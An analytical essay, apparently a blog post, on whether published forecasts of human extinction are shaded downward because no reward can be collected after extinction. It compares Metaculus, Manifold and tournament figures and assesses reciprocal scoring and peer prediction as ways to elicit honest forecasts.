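Some forecasters may care more about what others do with their forecast than about looking wise. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park if the chance of rain is low and in a banquet hall if it is high. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. If the true chance is just below the mayor's threshold, the forecaster can move the ceremony indoors by exaggerating slightly.

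Suppose a foundation announces that it will pay for pandemic shelters if the forecast for extinction by 2100 exceeds 3%. A forecaster who believes 2% and wants the shelters built might report 4%. If humanity survives, this lowers their score by about 3 Baseline points in 2100. Somebody who fears that a high number would lead to bad regulation or cause despair has a similar reason to report a number lower than they believe. Sempere and Lawsen mention a similar problem with epidemics: the Ebola forecast that leads to the fewest deaths may not be the most accurate one.

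A single user can hardly move the median forecast of 1,800 people, so this motive makes more sense on questions with few forecasters, or for a well-known expert whose forecast gets quoted. Boutilier proposes paying experts enough to offset what they would gain or lose from the decision. The decision-maker has to know roughly how much that is, and no number of points would compensate someone who thinks the shelters might save humanity.

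There is at least one documented attempt to mislead forecasters with false information, though on a much smaller matter than extinction. Sempere and Lawsen recount that in 2017 Delphi Analytica published an apparently fake poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead in a race for the US Senate. On PredictIt, a real-money market, the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who looked into the poll thought its makers mainly wanted to fool the press and only secondarily to move the market. On extinction, the public record seems to contain only jokes about bidding low and suspicions that some people mean them.

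### Honesty and pride

Ottaviani and Sørensen begin from the view that forecasters are "presumed honest, unless proven strategic". They quote the economists Keane and Runkle, who argued that professional forecasters answer surveys truthfully because they sell the same forecasts to customers who want accuracy. That argument doesn't apply to an extinction question, because no customer will ever find out who was accurate.

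Other reasons for honesty still apply. Sempere and Lawsen report that users of Metaculus and GJ Open frown on people who chase a good score at other forecasters' expense, but warn that this could change as prizes grow. One of the two, a teammate of the forecaster who openly expected to stop caring about his points, took care to say that he didn't share that attitude. *Mantic Monday* notes that many people have made forecasts for 2100 and beyond, which suggests that money and reputation are not their only motives.

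A norm like this has to be stronger to counter status than to counter points. Valuing each point of accuracy for its own sake at a thousandth of a leaderboard point was enough to keep a forecast for 2100 nearly honest. If a user with that value believes 10% but reports 1%, this lowers their expected accuracy by about 21 points, a loss they value at 0.02 of a leaderboard point. A single approving reply from someone they admire probably matters more to them. Pride in accuracy would have to be far stronger to outweigh that approval, as it may well be in people who forecast unpaid in their spare time.

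Approval can also encourage honesty when forecasters publish their reasoning, because readers can check the argument instead of judging only whether a figure like 1% sounds reasonable. Sempere and Lawsen observe that other forecasters often point out the flaws in an unconvincing rationale. Somebody who believes 10% and claims 1% therefore has to invent an argument for 1% and defend it against criticism.

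## Do the published figures show a bias?

jzima's Metaculus question on human extinction before 2100 stood at 1% in January 2025, with 1,285 forecasters, and at 1% in October, with about 1,800. That figure alone can't show whether forecasters understated what they believed. But other people have answered similar questions for different rewards or for none, and some have forecast disasters that many people would survive. If people give lower forecasts for extinction because nobody would be left to collect a reward, a comparison with those answers might reveal it.

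The table lists the most recent figures. The superforecasters' 1% comes from a post that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament. The AI researchers' 5% comes from a survey of 2,778 people in 2023, as quoted in a comment on a Manifold market that DismalScientist runs. The last row comes from a February 2026 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently of people who work on existential risk. Of those surveyed, 59 let the organisers publish their answers.

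| Who | Event | Date | People | Figure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, jzima | Extinction before 2100 | Oct 2025 | about 1,800 | 1% | Points in 2100 |
| Metaculus, lbiii | AI cuts population below 5,000 before 2100 | Oct 2025 | 76 | 2% | Points in 2100 |
| Metaculus, will_aldred | Extinction within five years of AGI | Oct 2025 | 142 | 2% | Points by 2036 |
| Manifold, Dillard | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 814 | 14% | Mana |
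| Tournament superforecasters, Hadshar | Population below 5,000 by 2100 | Oct 2022 | about 89 | 1% | Money, but not for the outcome |
| Tournament experts, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* | Same | Oct 2022 | about 80 | 6% | Same |
| AI researchers, DismalScientist | Extremely bad long-run outcome from AI | 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | None for accuracy |
| Forum survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Feb 2026 | 59 | 25% | None for accuracy |

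The figures range from 1% to 25%, but the events they describe differ too much for a direct comparison. Permanent disempowerment, for example, could leave everybody alive. Even two similar Metaculus questions have forecasts that look odd together, with 2% for AI alone and 1% for all causes combined. These forecasts could be consistent, since lbiii's question about AI allows up to 4,999 survivors and jzima's question about all causes allows none. But the difference is more likely due to who answered, as one question had 76 forecasters and the other had about 1,800.

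### A tournament that didn't pay for the outcome

Nobody in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament stood to earn anything in 2100, which makes it useful here. Its organisers recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. (Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably swapped.) Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both with a team. The tournament defined "extinction" as a population below 5,000 and a "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

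Besides offering prizes for persuasive arguments, the organisers used reciprocal scoring on questions beyond 2030, rewarding participants for predicting what the others would say. Participants gave these predictions separately from their own forecasts. Someone who believed the probability was 20% could enter 20%, predict that most others would say 1%, and lose no reward by being honest. The formula with *w* therefore gives no reason to misstate a forecast for 2100 in this tournament.

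Superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. Both groups worked under the same reward scheme, so the scheme alone can't explain the gap, though superforecasters could have brought habits from earlier contests.

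Some of the gap comes from who joined and who stayed. In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one reader quotes the organisers' figures that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who joined such an unusual project were more open than most to strange conclusions.

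Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* rejects the suspicion that superforecasters gave low estimates because nobody could congratulate them after extinction. It gives three reasons. Most of the money rewarded other things, the organisers mainly relied on people with good records to be honest, and the probabilities were too small for anyone to bother adjusting them. I find the first reason the most convincing. The third applies to someone choosing between 0.4% and 3%, but not to someone who believes the risk is 20%.

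One participant who put the probability of AI extinction at 22% offered a different explanation. The question documents mentioned two earlier estimates, one of them 10%, and this participant thought many people took those as the "doomer" opinion and didn't want to go higher. If so, the fear of looking extreme would have pushed forecasts down even without scoring.

#### How the short-run forecasts turned out

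By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate on these questions as experts forecasting in their own fields. The best and worst participant groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that assumed nothing would change.

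Both groups also underestimated AI progress. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

Forecasters would be alive to collect a reward on a mathematics question, so the lack of a reward after extinction can't explain those errors. Superforecasters may have expected AI to improve slowly, and their 0.38% estimate for AI extinction may partly reflect the same mistake. But this doesn't make the experts' 3% right. The institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-run risk.

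The tournament's organisers suggest that missing feedback could even push estimates up. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of embarrassment. If so, the lack of feedback may free forecasters to give very high estimates as well as very low ones.

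### Disasters that leave someone to collect

Most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and could still collect their points. If the missing reward after extinction pulls forecasts down, we would expect extinction forecasts to be too low compared with forecasts of smaller disasters. But extinction forecasts should be lower anyway, because few disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, and it is hard to know how much lower they should be.

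The superforecasters in the tournament are a benchmark because they were not going to be scored in 2100. The last column shows the share of each catastrophe risk that they thought would end in extinction. I divided the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast, so the result only roughly shows what a typical forecaster believed.

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
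|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

On Metaculus, where the two forecasts are 33% and 1%, the share is only about 3%. With the superforecasters' share of 11%, the Metaculus forecast for extinction would be 3.6%, and with the experts' share of 30%, it would be about 10%.

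The best hint of a downward bias in the published figures is that Metaculus users are much more pessimistic than superforecasters about disasters they might survive, but no more pessimistic about extinction. The different dates don't fully explain the gap in catastrophe forecasts, because according to Astral Codex Ten, the Metaculus forecast was already 30% in the summer of 2022, when the superforecasters' was 9%. Metaculus users would have reason to think extinction less likely if they attributed much less of the risk to AI, but the two groups' figures for AI's share of global catastrophes are similar. The Metaculus figure was 27% in October 2025, and the superforecasters' medians imply 24%.

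If shading explained the whole difference, and Metaculus users roughly shared superforecasters' beliefs about how disasters unfold, *w* would be about 0.27. Metaculus users would then be behaving as if a point kept about a quarter of its value after extinction.

I wouldn't rely on that number. The tournament's threshold was 5,000 survivors, while jzima's question requires everyone to die, and many people think a few hunters or submarine crews would survive. Only 413 people forecast the population fall, and they may worry more than the 1,800 who forecast extinction. The share also depends on beliefs about the disaster itself, since the table shows it nearly a hundred times higher for AI than for natural pathogens under the same reward scheme. A fourfold difference between two websites could easily come from different beliefs about who survives a nuclear winter.

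### The Ragnarök questions

Some people have said that Metaculus's extinction forecasts contradict one another. The essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares 0.3% for extinction before 2100, the forecast on the direct question at the time, with 12.16% for a population loss of more than 95%. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* made the same criticism of Metaculus and thought Manifold's forecasts were no better.

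The 12.16% combines answers to several questions in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*. Users estimate the chance that some catastrophe cuts the population by at least 10% within five years. For each possible cause, they also estimate how likely it is to be responsible if such a catastrophe happens, and how likely a catastrophe from that cause is to kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the three answers gives the risk of near-extinction from each cause, and adding these risks gives the total.

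For AI, the latest available answers are:

- 33% for a catastrophe of any kind (October 2025)
- 25% for AI being the cause (Metaculus, June 2026, 468 forecasters)
- 30% for an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people (Metaculus, September 2025, 309 forecasters)

The product is about 2.5%. Other causes probably add little. In a summary that the series' author updated in September 2023, using forecasts weighted by users' track records, AI accounted for 3.39 of the total 3.66 percentage points. If AI's share is unchanged, the figure for near-extinction from all causes is now about 2.7%.

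A 95% loss would leave roughly 400 million people alive, about as many as lived on Earth in the fourteenth century. Someone can consistently give this a 2.7% chance and extinction a 1% chance if they expect the survivors to recover from most such collapses. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made this point when the two figures were 3.5% and 0.5%. Those figures were consistent if such a collapse had a 14% chance of ending in extinction.

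Metaculus has a question on that missing step. Its users put the chance of extinction within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million at 22%, although only 44 people had answered by October 2025. Multiplying 2.7% by 22% gives an implied extinction risk of 0.6%, which is lower than the direct forecast of 1%. The same allowance for survivors, applied to the essay's older figures, gives an implied risk of 2.7%, about nine times the direct forecast of 0.3%. The gap was therefore real at the time, but it has since disappeared.

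It could easily come back, because the implied figure depends heavily on one unstable answer. Metaculus put the chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people at 65% in October 2024, 57% that December and 30% by September 2025. Using the 65% figure, the implied chance of near-extinction from AI would be 5.4% instead of 2.5%. Questions with fewer forecasters are even less reliable. In January 2025, Metaculus showed 23.9% on the version for catastrophes from "other" causes, which only 30 people had answered. A commenter on the Forum also pointed out that different people answer each question, so the totals could be inconsistent even if every forecaster is consistent.

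Another reason the comparison can't settle whether the missing reward biases forecasts is that near-extinction has nearly the same incentive problem as extinction. A forecaster has at most a one-in-twenty chance of surviving the loss of 95% of the population. If forecasters shade both numbers down, the two may be consistent with each other and both be too low.

However, the same fact is a good test of whether Metaculus users maximise points. Suppose an AI catastrophe that falls short of the 95% threshold leaves 70% of people alive on average. A user is then at least 14 times as likely to be alive to collect points after a No as after a Yes, so *w* is at most 1/14. A user who believed 65% and cared only about points should have entered no more than 12%. A user who entered 65% to maximise points must have believed at least 96%. I think it far more likely that most of these users entered what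 they thought. The question isn't due to resolve until June 2101, so they had little reason to do anything else.

### Do markets and surveys agree?

A commenter on LessWrong argued that the bias on extinction markets can't be very bad. The commenter thought that Metaculus, Manifold and expert surveys all gave estimates of 5–10%, which suggested that none of these methods was badly flawed. Someone replied that the agreement shows only that the methods are correlated, and that the market is probably just another survey with strange weights.

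Manifold currently puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%, while Metaculus puts the chance of a slightly broader event at 2%. Neither site can reward a correct forecast of human extinction, but if that were the main influence on the figures, both should be near zero. The sevenfold difference must come from something else, such as who uses each site or having to tie up play money for 74 years to bet No on Manifold.

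The survey of AI researchers is only loosely comparable with Manifold and Metaculus, because it concerned the long-run effect of advanced AI and had no 2100 deadline. According to the comment on DismalScientist's market, the median was 5% for a question about AI's overall effect on humanity and 10% for one specifically about humans losing control of AI, even though the second event sounds narrower. Researchers got no reward for accuracy on either question.

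The tournament's organisers found an even larger effect of this kind when they surveyed the public. When they asked for odds instead of percentages, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million, according to a reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller for tournament participants. Even if it were a thousand times smaller for them, it would exceed the tenfold understatement that the formula gives for a rare event when *w* is 0.1. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

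The tournament also allows a comparison between more similarly worded questions. Reciprocal scoring applied only to questions beyond 2030, so the organisers presumably scored extinction forecasts for 2030 against what happens. If so, the same superforecasters answered the same question for different dates under two reward schemes. Extinction from natural causes is the best case to check, because the chance of a large asteroid strike hardly changes from one decade to the next.

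The superforecasters' medians were 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. Each works out to roughly one chance in two million per year, so they didn't lower the 2030 forecast, whose outcome might count, relative to the others. But this is a weak test because they had almost no incentive to lower it. Entering zero instead of 0.0004% improves a Brier score by less than a billionth. The result mostly shows that superforecasters didn't automatically go lower when a question had a real scoring date, perhaps because they estimated a yearly rate and multiplied.

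A later project by the institute, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, offers better evidence about motives. According to Karger, the concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics seem to have believed that the danger was real but further off. If they had said 0.1% because high forecasts are never rewarded or look foolish, it would be odd for them to say 30% about a date when they certainly couldn't collect a reward.

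People also make forecasts that can't earn a reward. Seventy-one Metaculus users have estimated when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300, with a median of February 2046. If that happens, nobody will be left to score the question, so at least some people enjoy working out an answer for its own sake.

### A median of 1% and a mean of 19%

By January 2025, 44 people had answered lbiii's question on whether AI will cut the population below 5,000. Their median was 1.0% and their mean was 19.1%. Half of them answered 1% or less, so if the mean is a plain average, the other half must have averaged at least 37%.

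The mean forecast is often well above the median on these questions. When 70 people had answered will_aldred's question about extinction after AGI, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 13.2%. On Tamay's question about whether a climate disaster will kill at least 95% of people, the median among 188 forecasters was 1.0% and the mean was 6.6%.

The gap between the median and the mean could come from shading or from honest disagreement. Some pessimists might report 30% because they believe it, while others who also believe 30% report 0.1% because it scores better. That would give a low median and a much higher mean. Honest disagreement would produce the same pattern, because forecasts can't fall below zero. When most people say about 1%, a few who say 50% pull the mean up, and nobody can pull it down by the same amount. On the Ragnarök question about AI, the median in December 2024 was near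 the middle of the scale, at 57%, and the mean was close to it, at 55.5%.

The high forecasts show that many users aren't chasing points. Someone who reports 37% until 2100 gives up 67 of the 99.9 Baseline points that the lowest allowed forecast would earn if humanity survives. But some people may enter high numbers as a joke or a protest. Eight or nine people entering 99.9% could have produced lbiii's 19.1% by themselves, and the two published averages can't rule this out.

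jzima's question gives a little more detail. In January 2025 its 1% came with a range of 0.1% to 8%, presumably the middle half of the forecasts. If so, about a quarter of users were at or very near the lowest forecast Metaculus allows. They may be maximising points, or they may honestly think the risk is smaller than the slider can show.

Shading by that quarter of forecasters could have lowered the community prediction from 8% to 1% at most. This assumes that all of them were shading and believed the risk was above 8%. Moving them to the top of the list would then shift the median to the present 75th percentile, which is 8%. If only one in five of them were shading, the correct median would be at the present 55th percentile, probably not far above 1%. Subtler shading, such as entering 1% when one believes 5%, would add to this effect, but it can't be distinguished from a sincere forecast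 of 1%.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

In all these comparisons, the people, the wording or the date changes along with the reward. An organiser could solve this by giving everyone the same extinction question and slider, then randomly choosing half to receive a flat fee and telling the other half that they will receive a score on the closing date. A closing date such as 2036 would be better than 2100, because participants might expect to be alive when it arrives.

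Both groups should also forecast the chance of a 10% fall in the population by the same date. People who expect a score may think harder, which could legitimately change either forecast. If the promise of a score lowered the extinction forecasts but not the population forecasts, the likely explanation would be that forecasters can't collect a reward after extinction.

The range on jzima's question suggests that forecasters typically differ by more than a factor of ten. By a standard calculation, the experiment would then need about 30 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a tenfold understatement, and about 350 per group to detect a halving. Metaculus already has several times that many people forecasting on its main extinction question. A null result would be informative only if participants cared about their scores, so the organiser might need to offer money.

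A smaller laboratory experiment could test the mechanism directly. Participants would see a bag with nine white balls and one black, and would state the chance of drawing the black one. If the black ball came out, the session would end and they would keep only part of what their score had earned. The organiser would know *w*, and would know that participants' belief should be 10%. A participant who cares only about the average payment should report 5.3% if half the earnings survive a black ball and 1.1% if a tenth survive. The organiser could count how many participants work this out and how many just say 10%.

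Neither experiment appears to have a published result. The closest planned work is the Forecasting Research Institute's project on better ways to elicit low probabilities. A commenter on *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* understood the project as measuring how reliably people handle small numbers and trying other formats, such as comparisons between risks. That could show whether forecasters who say 1% mean 1% or one in 100,000, but it wouldn't test the effect of rewards because it varies only the wording.

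## Can forecasters be rewarded for predicting one another?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 against the outcome until 2100, but an organiser can compare it with other people's forecasts the day after collecting them. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method of the same name, which rewards forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another independent group.

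The organiser recruits people who have forecast well on questions with known answers and divides them into two groups that have no contact. Everyone answers the same question. Members of a group can share evidence and argue, but each enters their own number. The organiser rewards each forecaster according to how close their number is to the *other* group's median. A median works better than an average because a few extreme answers could shift an average a lot.

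Suppose the prize is $100, minus $1 for each squared percentage point between a forecaster's entry and the other group's median for extinction. If that median is 3%, someone who entered 4% gets $99 and someone who entered 10% gets $51. The money arrives within days, so forecasters can enjoy it whether or not humanity survives the century, and the ratio *w* no longer matters.

The payment doesn't depend on the right answer, so the method relies on each group expecting the other to look for the truth. A forecaster who expects this, and has no other clue to what the other group will say, can do no better than enter their own best estimate.

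### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues use an example to show what can go wrong. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick Google search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see one another's answers. Each wins a large prize if all three answers match, and otherwise nobody wins anything.

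An *equilibrium* is a set of answers in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. This game has three, in which everyone answers 0, everyone answers 100 million, or everyone answers 500 million. Anna wins only by matching Bob and Charlie, so if they answer 0, she has to answer 0 too, even if she has done the modelling and is sure that 0 is wrong. The equilibria at 0 and 100 million also take less work, since nobody has to build a model.

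Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the game does. An answer of 0 or 100 million can't match hers, so it wins nothing, and Bob and Charlie have to do the modelling too. Only the 500 million equilibrium is left. The argument needs four assumptions:

- At least one forecaster works hard whatever the others do.
- The others know this, though they needn't know who it is.
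- The prize is worth more than the trouble of working hard.
- Everyone expects that people who work hard will reach the same answer.

The fourth is hard to accept for extinction, because superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed widely after months of argument.

The argument works for a million forecasters as well as for three, because one forecaster like Anna can keep everyone who doesn't match her from winning the prize. In practice, though, Karger and colleagues reward closeness to a median, which one person can hardly move. If eleven members of a twelve-person group enter 0 and Anna enters 500 million, the median is 0, and the other group does best to enter 0 as well. Under the median rule, forecasters stop giving lazy answers only if most of a group works hard and the other group knows it.

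### When everyone expects 1%

In the same way, a group can keep giving a forecast that its members have shaded away from their real beliefs. Imagine two groups of twelve people, whose estimates of the probability of human extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 50%. They have all seen the 1% forecast on Metaculus, and each person expects the other group to enter 1%, perhaps because they think its members shade their forecasts.

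If everyone competing for the $100 prize expects a median of 1%, someone who believes 10% gets $19 for saying so and someone who believes 50% gets nothing, but either gets $100 for entering 1%. So everyone enters 1%, both medians are 1%, and everyone collects the full prize. The organiser sees two independent groups in perfect agreement. If they had all expected 30%, they would all have entered 30%, and no one would have gained by entering another number.

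Caring about accuracy weakens the trap. In a model by Karger and colleagues, forecasters lose α for each squared point of distance from the truth and π for each squared point of distance from the other forecasters' average. The best report, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* writes it, is a weighted average:

(α × own belief + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

The table applies this to forecasters who expect everyone else to say 1%.

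| Believed chance of extinction | No value on accuracy | α is a thousandth of π | α is a tenth of π | α equals π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.01% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 1.05% | 5.5% | 25.5% |

If forecasters value accuracy only a thousandth as much as the prize, that preference has almost no effect here. It was enough on Metaculus's 2100 question because the reward was so remote.

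Forecasters in the model report honestly anyway, because their own research is their only clue to what others will report. Someone whose research points to 10% expects other people's research to point to about 10% too, so the two terms in the formula agree. On extinction, forecasters have many other clues, including every figure a platform has published.

In theory, forecasters could reason their way from 1% to 10%. Suppose everyone believes 10%, knows that the others do too, and places some value on accuracy. Each should then report slightly more than 1%, expect the others to do the same, and therefore report slightly more again. This reasoning stops only at 10%. But if α is a tenth of π, closing half the gap takes between seven and eight rounds, and if α is a thousandth of π, it takes nearly 700. Few people will reason that far or trust twenty strangers to do so.

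### Ten questions about 30 June

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide.

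The researchers paid every participant $5 and randomly assigned each to one of three ways of winning a $100 bonus: accuracy under a Brier score, closeness to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions, or a lottery that ignored accuracy.

For each question, participants gave five numbers, which they thought the answer had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. The table shows the median participant's squared error on the middle number and on all five together. Errors are given in standard deviations above or below the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

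| Bonus for | People | Error, middle number | Error, all five numbers | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Accuracy (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The people paid to match superforecasters did about as well as those paid for accuracy on the middle number (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on all five numbers (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the lottery group on both measures. The result looks a little weaker if we compare averages instead of medians. On average, the matching group beat the lottery group by 0.12 and the accuracy group beat it by 0.18.

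The trial therefore shows that people will work for a prize that depends on other forecasters, but it didn't test two groups trying to predict each other. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that participants may have thought superforecasters were much closer to the truth than they were, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest than a group of equals would have. The instructions also told participants that accuracy was the best way to win. The superforecasters were competing for their own accuracy prizes, so the target was still tied to the real outcome.

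Participants paid to match superforecasters didn't get especially close. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, compared with 122,000 for the people paid to match them and 117,000 for the lottery group. Any gain in accuracy probably came from doing more research, not from guessing what superforecasters would say.

The questions also made it easy for forecasters to converge on the truth. Anyone predicting the panel's forecast for oil could look up that day's price, as the panel presumably would, and all four groups had medians of $71 or $72. There is no comparable figure to look up for extinction. The superforecasters had also earned their reputation on questions that resolved, so we can't tell from the trial whether a similar panel's forecast is a good target for people to predict on a question about 2100.

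### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

The second study used questions that nobody can ever score. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted any one of eleven policies or either of two bundles of them. Over two weeks they read epidemiological models and argued on message boards, and each forecaster could win a bonus for being close to the other team's median.

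The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected the most from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives in 2020, and the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and found that they partly matched. Studies also found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little, for example, but several found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders than the teams' ranking implied. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* expressed excitement about the method but said a perfect match wouldn't have been too impressive, because forecasters could have found the leading paper on the subject and reported its results. Two teams could also agree with each other because both used that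 paper.

The teams agreed closely about the policies but badly underestimated total deaths, which could eventually be checked. Their combined median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had already reported nearly 317,000 deaths for the year by 29 September. This is only one epidemic, and other projections for 2020 were similar at the time.

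Nineteen participants completed an anonymous survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and estimated the average difference at 15%. Seven of the nineteen also agreed that they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. The platform displayed that median after the first four days, so they could easily have copied it.

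A 15% difference would be harmless on an extinction question, since it would turn a belief of 10% into a report of 8.5%. But these forecasters had no published consensus to aim for on the effect of a mask mandate. If they had believed 10% and expected the other team to say 1%, they would have had a reason to shift their reports much further.

### Can a good record rule out shared bias?

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for reproducing any bias they expect the other group to have. Karger and colleagues reply that the organiser should use only forecasters with strong records. Superforecasters have done well on subjects from elections to economic output, so anyone who assumes they are biased and adjusts for it will usually lose money.

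There is no such record for extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which recommends reciprocal scoring for this subject, says that two teams may agree because they share the same misconceptions. It also says that the method works only if each team believes the other cares purely about the truth, and neither can guess the other's views in advance.

The second condition has become harder to meet because the Persuasion Tournament's medians are now public. A member of a new panel can look up the superforecasters' median of 1% for extinction before doing any work. If that figure is too low, the prize still goes to those who repeat it.

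Superforecasters have been wrong as a group, as they were about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Suppose somebody had good reasons in 2022 to give AI a 50% chance of a gold-medal result by 2025. An ordinary scoring rule would have penalised them less than the superforecasters once the result was known. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised them in 2022 because it would have compared their forecast only with the superforecasters' median, and nobody would have corrected the penalty later.

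Under ordinary scoring, forecasters can expect no feedback on long-range questions for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that this makes them careless, and that reciprocal scoring should make them more careful because they learn their score within days. It hypothesizes that their accuracy will therefore fall more slowly as questions reach further into the future. But the feedback measures how well forecasters predicted other people's opinions, so that is the skill they will learn.

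An organiser can reduce the circularity as the Persuasion Tournament did, by asking forecasters for their own beliefs separately and paying them only for predictions of other people's beliefs. Forecasters are then predicting sincere answers. But the organiser is again collecting unpaid opinions about extinction, and a forecaster who does weeks of research earns something for it only if members of the other group reach similar conclusions.

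#### Knowledge that the other group lacks

A forecaster who knows something important has no reason to use it if the other team doesn't know it. Karger and colleagues imagine someone who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of fifty has a 0.5% chance of missing it, so the forecaster should assume the team will take it into account. A team of twelve, as in the COVID-19 study, would have a 28% chance of missing it.

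A forecaster who finds the article still has to persuade most of the team before the median moves. And some of the most relevant knowledge about extinction shouldn't be shared. A biologist who knows how to make a pathogen far more dangerous might believe that the risk is high but have excellent reasons not to tell 49 teammates why. Under reciprocal scoring, that biologist does best by entering the same number as everyone else.

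#### Laziness and cheating

To discourage low effort, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation among teammates, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to discussions, and having outside judges rate their arguments. These measures should increase effort, but they should also bring back the herding that comes with caring what colleagues think. Astral Codex Ten describes a related danger that depends on who takes part. If good forecasters expect the other group to include many weak ones, they will submit the answer they think weak forecasters would give.

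Two friends on opposing teams could also cheat, for example by telling each other their team's current median. The proposed safeguards are anonymous membership, monitoring, more than two teams, and comparing each forecast with those of randomly chosen people. These safeguards make secret contact harder but can't stop people from converging on a number that everyone already knows.

### Peer prediction

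When nobody can check an answer, the simplest incentive is to reward people for agreeing. Lehmann describes a computer game in which two strangers label the same picture and score if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Reciprocal scoring gives someone with an unusual view of extinction a similar incentive to report the forecast they expect from others instead of their own.

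*Peer prediction* is meant to make it possible to reward people for reporting a minority view. Each person's answer is used to predict what the next person will say, and the person is scored on that prediction. In an example from Lehmann, 20% of the papers submitted to a journal are good, and a reviewer likes 40% of good papers but only 10% of bad ones. Reviewers therefore like 16% of all papers. If a reviewer likes a paper, the chance that it is good rises from 20% to 50%, so the chance that a second reviewer will like it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 25%. If the first reviewer dislikes it, the chance that the second will like it is about 14%.

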